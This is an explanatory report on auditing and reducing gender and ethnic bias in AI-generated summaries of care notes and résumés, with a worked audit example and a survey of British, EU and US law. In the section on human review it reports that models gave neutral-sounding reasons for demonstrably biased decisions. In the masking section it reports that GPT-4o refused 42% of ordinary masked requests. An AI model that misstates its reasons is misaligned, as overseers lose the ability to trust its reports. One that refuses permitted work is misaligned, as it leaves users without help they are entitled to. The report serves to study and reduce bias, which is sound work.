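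### When a person reads the summary

Nghiem and colleagues used models as judges, and no recruiters took part. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested how summaries affect people's shopping decisions, but they did not compare demographic groups.

Alessa and colleagues had several models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. In their replies to peer reviewers, they report that summaries by a larger model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, changed the classification of 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews.

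The classifier's own mistakes may account for part of this. It agreed with the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time, so if its mistakes on reviews and summaries were independent, about 15% of the pairs would appear to change even if no summary altered the sentiment. The share of such false changes is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is also hard to classify. Still, in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), three of the four models had change rates of only 14.5% to 16% on product reviews.

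In the buying test, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Both the paper and the university describe this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%. Those who read summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

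The researchers deliberately chose summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive, so the result doesn't mean that AI summaries generally increase sales by this much. In the earlier version of the paper, summaries made this error for only about 4% of product reviews, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. If 4% of summaries each raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase would be 1.3 points, before allowing for summaries that made a review less positive. The test didn't include summaries written by people, so it can't show whether AI summaries mislead readers more than human ones do.

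The experiment is still relevant to demographic bias, because it shows how much a wrongly framed summary can matter to its reader. Suppose a tool makes a worrying care note sound reassuring for 6% of women and 3% of men, and each such summary lowers the chance of extra help by 32 points. The tool would reduce women's approval rate by 1.9 points and men's by 1.0, a gap of about 1 point. For the few people with a wrongly reassuring summary, though, the effect would be large. (A care manager might react less strongly than a shopper, or more.)

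Alessa and colleagues also found that 10.12% of the summaries were noticeably more similar to the beginning of the source text than to its middle. This could widen a gap between groups if notes about one group tend to put the important facts last.

### When people follow biased advice

Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice the AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people who screened résumés alongside simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of certain races. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that people followed even a moderately biased system up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that people without AI help chose candidates from each group equally often.

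The 90% figure is a maximum, and the AI in this experiment told people whom to choose. A summary usually makes no recommendation, so its influence may be weaker, but it may also be harder to resist. A recruiter who has read the applications can disagree with "interview candidate 3", but cannot object that a summary omits a qualification without knowing that the candidate has it.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines whether biased AI also changes people's own judgments. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time, but they chose it 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

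A new group of 50 people judged each set of faces, then saw the classifier's answer. Before this stage they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with the classifier they chose it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the final round. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they weren't simply copying it.

When people worked with other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow significantly. They also changed their answer less often, in 11% of disagreements with a person compared with 33% of disagreements with the classifier. Much of this difference came from the label. People changed their answer 32% of the time when human answers were labelled as AI, and 17% of the time when the classifier's answers were labelled as human. A summary marked as AI-generated might therefore carry more weight than the same text from a colleague,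 although judging faces for half a second is very different from reading a care file.

The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point slant, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slant, it chose "more sad" every time. The same guessing effect can make other image classifiers exaggerate patterns in their training data.

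In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. After seeing these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

People who estimated the direction of moving dots made smaller errors after working with an accurate algorithm and became more biased after working with a biased one. They rated the biased algorithm's influence on them as lower than the accurate one's, although the two effects were equally large. Asking staff whether a tool has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

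None of these main experiments used written summaries, and the researchers did not test how long the effects last. They call the process a snowball effect, but the main experiment covered only one round, from people to a classifier and back to people. In that experiment, they did not train a second classifier on the answers of people influenced by the first.

### When summaries become source text

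Organisations often reuse text written by AI tools. A social worker may start next year's review from this year's summary, and a scribe's draft becomes part of the record that another tool later summarises. If the first summary of Mrs Hughes omits her falls and says she is "coping at home", a second tool given only that summary cannot restore that information.

Reuse also makes an audit harder to interpret. Suppose social workers' notes have a 4-point gap between women and men in mentions of anxiety, and a tool adds 3 points whenever it summarises a set of files. From the second year on, half the text in each file comes from the previous year's summaries and half from new notes by social workers:

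| Year | Gap in the source text | Gap in the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| Eventually | 7.0 | 10.0 |

An auditor who tests the tool every year will find that it adds 3 points to the gap each time and will count the rest of the gap as inherited. By the third year, however, 2.25 of the 6.25 inherited points come from the tool's own earlier summaries. The auditor can detect this only by measuring the gap separately in the parts of the file that people wrote.

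The gap levels off in this example because social workers keep adding new notes. If each summary were based only on the last one, the gap would keep growing by 3 points a year until one group had no mentions left to lose or the other could gain no more. A tool that narrowed gaps would have the opposite effect, and one that dropped half of all mentions in every round would eventually remove both the mentions and the gap.

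Repeated use can also change a model's choices without retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups of language models that received recommendations based on the group's earlier choices. The models and the options stayed the same, so any cascade had to come from the shared history. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but a hiring system in which one model receives another's shortlist has a similar structure. Including people may dampen these effects. The paper cites work by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups of AI models revising stories lost diversity, while groups that also included people kept a better balance of creativity and diversity.

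### Training on generated text

Bias can also feed back more slowly, through training. If summaries and the decisions based on them end up in a later model's training data, that model may learn the earlier one's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound this way, becoming deeper with each new model.

Experiments on simpler systems provide some support for this. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied classifiers retrained on a growing dataset, where new data came partly from people and partly from the current model's predictions. Retraining made the classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

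It is less certain that language models become more biased with every generation. Their developers filter the training data and train the models further on human ratings, which could add to a bias or reduce it. Rickman found clear gender differences in Gemma's care summaries but none in Llama 3's, although both models came out in 2024. If bias simply accumulated in the text that all developers use, we would expect the two models to be about equally biased.

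None of these studies followed a demographic gap through successive summaries of the same people's files. An auditor could test a particular tool for this with matched pairs of notes, one labelled "Mr" and the other "Mrs". The auditor would summarise both, add the same new notes to each summary and summarise again, for three or four rounds. Repeating the process with two identical copies of one version would show how much summaries diverge by chance. If the "Mr" and "Mrs" summaries diverge faster than those of the identical copies, reuse is making the label effect larger.

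## Reducing the difference, retesting and reporting the result

The right remedy depends on which part of the gap is largest: inherited bias, the extra gap from content or the label effect.

| Remedy | What it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another model | Extra gap from content, label effect | A full new test |
| Hiding names, titles and pronouns | Label effect | Lost facts |
| Extracting facts into a form first | Extra gap from content, and the label effect if the form omits the cue | Facts that have no field |
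| Asking for fairness in the prompt | Label effect, unreliably | Almost nothing |
| Rewriting slanted source text | Inherited bias | Changes to the writer's meaning |
| Running the same input again | Unstable summaries | Several times as many runs |
| Human review | Any part that the reviewer notices | Staff time |

### Choosing another model

Changing the model is a sensible first step if the vendor allows it, because the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. In Rickman's tests, Gemma described women's and men's health differently, while Llama 3 did not. Young and Matthews cite an audit of five commercial models in emergency triage. Swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, though some of that spread may be noise.

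Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés and found that neither a model's family nor its size predicted how evenly it treated groups. To choose a fair model, the team therefore has to run its own matched pairs through each candidate model. It also has to check for omissions and unsupported content, because a model with a smaller label effect could still write worse summaries for everyone.

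### Hiding the identity cue

Software can replace "Mrs Hughes" with a neutral placeholder and "she" with "they" before the model sees the note, then restore the originals in the finished summary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested hiding names, but not restoring them, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 female and 12 male names. With the names visible, five models scored the women an average of 0.16 points higher than the men on a scale from 1 to 10. Hiding the names removed nearly all of this difference.

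Masking the name was almost bound to reduce the gap, because the name was the only difference between the two versions. Hiding it made the requests identical, so any remaining gap was noise. Even then, 17% of the pairs received different scores. The experiment confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but it can't show how well masking works on notes that contain other demographic clues.

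It also showed that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder in capital letters had replaced the name, so the team had to leave the model out of that analysis. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hiding details generally made models perform worse, and that the more capable models lost the most. Reversible methods, such as replacing a name with an invented one, reduced performance less than deleting the name did. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help.

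Replacing only gendered words may reduce accuracy less. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) tried this on children's mental health notes, and the accuracy of software that detects anxiety rose by 0.5. Deleting a fifth of the sentences at random had the same effect, so the rise is little evidence that replacing the words improves accuracy, but there was no sign of a loss.

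#### Why masking has to come first

Masking names after a model has written a text is too late, because the wording can still reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still identified the gender of the original name 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones.

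The main clue was the word for "specialist". The models tended to write the neutral "Fachkraft" for women and the masculine "Fachmann" for men. The team's clean-up merged "Fachmann" with the feminine "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" separate, so a more thorough clean-up would have removed part of the signal. English has fewer such pairs. The result shows only that a later reader or model could pick up the difference, not that anyone would treat these applicants differently.

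#### Clues that survive and facts that disappear

Tan and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typically associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. For ethnicity, the model's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 with all the clues and 0.13 without any, and languages alone were enough to identify it. For gender, the score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four kinds of clue.

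These clues also affected the rankings. Across the 18 models, résumés with clues associated with Chinese men most often ranked highest, while those with clues associated with Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest. The team deliberately chose stereotyped clues, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

Removing every clue would also remove facts that the reader needs. The languages someone speaks are a strong clue to ethnicity, but a care manager needs to know them to decide whether to book an interpreter. Changing "her late husband" to "their late spouse" removes the clue to her sex but keeps the fact that her partner has died. The software needs to compare the haemoglobin reading of 125 with the threshold for the patient's sex before masking, and pass on whether the result is low.

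Restoring the cues can also introduce errors. If the masked note reads "they said they were coping", the software has to determine whether "they" refers to Mrs Hughes or her daughter.

### Extracting facts into a form first

A tool can also work in two steps, first filling in a form with fields for falls, washing, stairs, family support and the person's own view, then writing a summary from the form. If the falls field is empty, a reviewer can see that something may be missing, which is harder to notice in fluent prose. The summary step also doesn't have to choose among all the facts in a long file.

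The form has to leave out the name and title. Leininger and colleagues used profiles from a 23-item questionnaire, so the facts were already in a fixed format, but the models still received a name when they wrote the prose. They also instructed the models to make realistic assumptions where details were missing. That may suit a test résumé, but a care tool should leave missing fields blank.

The first step usually uses a language model too, so it could miss women's falls more often than men's. An auditor should test this step on its own with matched pairs, which is easier than comparing summaries because software can check one field against another. The main drawback of using fields is that some facts don't fit any of them, such as Mr Hughes having a stairlift but being afraid to use it.

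### Asking for fairness in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction such as "ignore the person's gender". Working with the Dutch employment and social security agency, Willem Huijzer and Jieying Chen tested several such instructions in *Discrimination by LLMs*, a study of decisions and summaries.

They used 70 invented requests of about 120 words, such as mortgage applications, each with balanced arguments for and against approval. They varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background, which was Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican. The text either stated the gender and background or implied them through a name. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer in English and Dutch, and recorded the probability of "yes".

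Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans, especially when the text stated these details. The widest gap was 19 percentage points, between African-American and European-American applicants in GPT-4o's Dutch answers. That figure comes from only 10 requests, because the researchers excluded those where the model was nearly certain of its answer.

#### The same decisions from masked summaries

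For the second task, the models summarised each text twice. A script masked the demographic words in the summary, and the researchers repeated the yes-or-no decision on the masked version. If the summaries had left out more of the arguments in favour of one group, that group's chance of a "yes" should have fallen.

Only one of 64 comparisons was statistically significant, for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. Chance alone would produce about three. In the significant comparison, the text implied the demographics according to the paper's results section, but stated them according to its conclusion. The summaries' length, sentiment and similarity to the source also barely differed between groups.

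So the bias in these models' decisions did not appear to carry over into what they selected for short summaries. But a 120-word request leaves little to omit, so the result may not hold for a long case file. The masking also prevented any reaction to the person's identity at the decision stage, but a care manager would know whether the summary was about a man or a woman.

#### Results of the fairness instructions

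For decisions, Huijzer and Chen compared a plain request with five instructions:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide independently of demographics | Plotted, with no separate figure |
| Consider the serious harm a decision can do | Plotted, with no separate figure |
| Act as an expert in unbiased decisions | Plotted, with no separate figure |
| The rules about demographics plus the expert role | Plotted, with no separate figure |
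| The rules, the role and step-by-step guidance | Gap 27.7% smaller on average |

The gap here is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. The paper's discussion gives 27.0% for the same result. A reduction of that size would shrink a 10-point gap to about 7 points. Across the five instructions, the gap shrank by an average of 14.6% when the text stated the demographics and 8.9% when it implied them. All five reduced GPT-4o's bias in English, but the results for GPT-3.5 were mixed.

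The researchers also tried these instructions on summaries, along with an instruction to copy sentences from the source. They didn't report the effects because there was so little bias to reduce.

Other tests are less encouraging. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and found no significant change in the gap between groups. Their confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about two fifths, but they tried only one wording of the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that asking models to give reasons for their decisions slightly increased the differences between groups on average, though not consistently.

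*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) may explain why results vary. Its four anti-bias instructions worked well in simple hiring tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added details about a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. An auditor should therefore test an instruction in the tool's full prompt, with realistic files.

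Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model itself. They found the patterns in its internal calculations that correspond to race and gender, and moved them to a midpoint between the groups. This kept every gap below 2.5 points, usually below 1, even when the only clue to race was a college the applicant had attended. It lowered one model family's scores on a general knowledge test by 1% to 3.7%, and other families' scores by less. Customers of commercial tools rarely have the access this requires. Developers who train their own system can instead remove gender information from the training process, as Peña, Fierrez and colleagues did for recruitment software in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025).

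### Rewriting slanted text

Correcting inherited bias requires changing the source text. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite slanted clinical notes before choosing a treatment, but this helped only a little. A rewrite can also delete a doubt that a clinician had good reason to record. A safer approach is for software to flag phrases such as "poor historian" and prompt the clinician who wrote the note to replace them with what they observed, while keeping the original on file.

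Rewriting finished summaries is another option, but it can improve one measure and worsen another. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) tested this approach on pairs of climate messages for different audiences. One model rewrote the messages, a second chose which rewrites to accept, and a third, not involved in the choice, rated how differently each pair treated its audiences. The best method lowered the average rating for gender by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 3.

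Reducing the gap in persuasive force, the index from Islam's earlier study, increased the average difference in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth. A team that reported only the index would have announced an improvement. Teams should judge a fix on at least one measure that they didn't use to design it.

### Running the same input again

Repeated runs can identify summaries that depend on chance, as they did with the résumé summaries. The tool could summarise each note five times and show the reader any fact that appears in only some versions.

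Comparing repeated runs works badly for the most consistent omissions. If the tool mentions Mrs Hughes's falls half of the time, five runs will differ in 94% of cases. If it mentions them only 5% of the time, the runs will differ in 23% of cases, and usually all five will leave the falls out. Repetition helps with unstable output, but a tool with a strong, steady bias can look stable.

### Human review

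A reviewer with the source text can correct any error, but cannot see a pattern between groups from one file. The manager who reads Mrs Hughes's summary never sees the one Mr Hughes would have received. Editing can also add slant, as when clinicians added stigmatising terms to scribes' drafts.

Asking the model to explain itself is little help. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for demonstrably biased decisions. A checklist would be more useful. For a care summary, it could list each need in the source note with a link to the passage, so that the reviewer can check whether the summary includes the need. Using the checklist takes up some of the time that the tool saves, so a team might use it only for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

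### A worked retest

Suppose a council tests its tool on 196 notes about women and 196 about men, with five runs of each version. Physical needs appear in 76% of the women's notes and 80% of the men's, an input gap of 4 points. The council then masks names, titles and pronouns, and tests again:

| Summaries that mention a physical need | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Men's notes | 70% | 66% |
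| Women's notes | 60% | 60% |
| Women's notes, relabelled as men's | 66% | 62% |
| **Output gap** | **10 points** | **6 points** |
| Inherited | 4 points | 4 points |
| Extra gap from content | 0 points | 0 points |
| Label effect | 6 points | 2 points |

The relabelled notes also change "husband" to "wife", which the masking software missed. That is why a label effect of 2 points remains.

The council could truthfully report that it had cut the label effect by two thirds. But the gap that care managers see has fallen by only 40%, and two thirds of what remains was already in the notes. The gap narrowed because the tool now leaves out more of the men's needs, while the women's summaries are no better than before.

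The improvement might also be due to chance. If the effect varies between notes as much as in the earlier sample-size example, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining label effect runs from about −1.5 to 5.5 points. Treating the two rounds as independent, the interval for the 4-point fall runs from about −1 to 9 points. Using the same notes in both rounds may narrow that interval. A council that tried several remedies and kept the best should confirm the result on new notes, because the best of several results is probably partly due to chance.

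### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge the result and repeat the test. For the second round above, the report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and settings | Product, model version, instructions, temperature, length limit and masking software |
| Date | 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Baseline | The 392 notes that the tool summarised |
| Identity cue | Titles, pronouns and gendered family words |
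| Texts and runs | 196 notes about each group, five runs of each version |
| Exclusions | 14 notes in which sex justified a different summary |
| Noise floor | Two runs of the same version disagree 20% of the time |
| Measures | Share of summaries that mention a physical need, chosen before the test |
| Average difference | Each group's rate, the output gap and its three parts, with confidence intervals |
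| Extreme differences | In 9 notes, at least four "Mr" summaries but at most one "Mrs" summary mentioned the need |

The extreme differences matter because an average difference of 2 points could come from a small effect in every note or a large effect in a few. The auditor should compare the number of extreme differences with the number that appear between two sets of runs of the same version.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) shows why a test needs a noise floor. Five models explained the same decisions about people from different groups, and all eight measures of the explanations differed with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its size was above zero. Almost any variation would pass that test, including variation between two runs of the same request. Veldanda also reports that two fairness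 instructions had no significant effect on length, tone or hedging. If much of the variation was random, a fairness instruction could not have removed that part.

The measures should cover wording as well as decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a clinical model can give the same answer for two patients but add an assumption about one of them, for instance that they don't take their medication. An audit report should record where the organisation keeps the source texts and drafts, so that others can check them. California already requires police to keep the first drafts of AI-written reports.

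### When to test again

A tool should be retested after a change to the model, its instructions, the length limit, the temperature, or the transcription or retrieval software. It should also be retested for a new use, such as moving from typed notes to recorded visits, or for a new group of users whose language or dialect the first test didn't include. Complaints and unexplained changes in approval rates are reasons to test early.

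Vendors can also update a model without telling customers, so a council should rerun a small fixed set of matched pairs every month or so. It should keep this set private, because a vendor who had it could tune the tool to those notes. The council should also retest as the tool's own earlier summaries make up more of the files.

### Legal duties

In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty doesn't prescribe a particular test, but in *Bridges*, a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force. The same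 reasoning seems to apply to a council that buys a summariser and relies on the vendor's assurance.

The EU's AI Act imposes more specific duties, but most have not yet taken effect. The Act treats some systems used in areas such as recruitment, public benefits, policing and asylum as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

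*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that the original text requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The high-risk rules might not apply to a summariser, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a summary that includes a judgement of how well Mrs Hughes is coping might count as profiling.

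The amended Act also allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. One condition, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. This matters most for inherited bias, because an auditor can measure a label effect on synthetic notes but needs real records to find out how notes differ between groups. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* states that the provision does not oblige organisations that use high-risk systems, or those that supply or use other AI systems, to look for bias.

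US federal law imposes no general duty to test AI tools for bias. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination whatever software an employer uses, but does not require an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain hiring tools. The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, so it may not cover a tool that only summarises applications.

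A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and other health care providers that receive federal money to start making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. A hospital should therefore check the rule's current status with a lawyer before deciding whether it has to comply.
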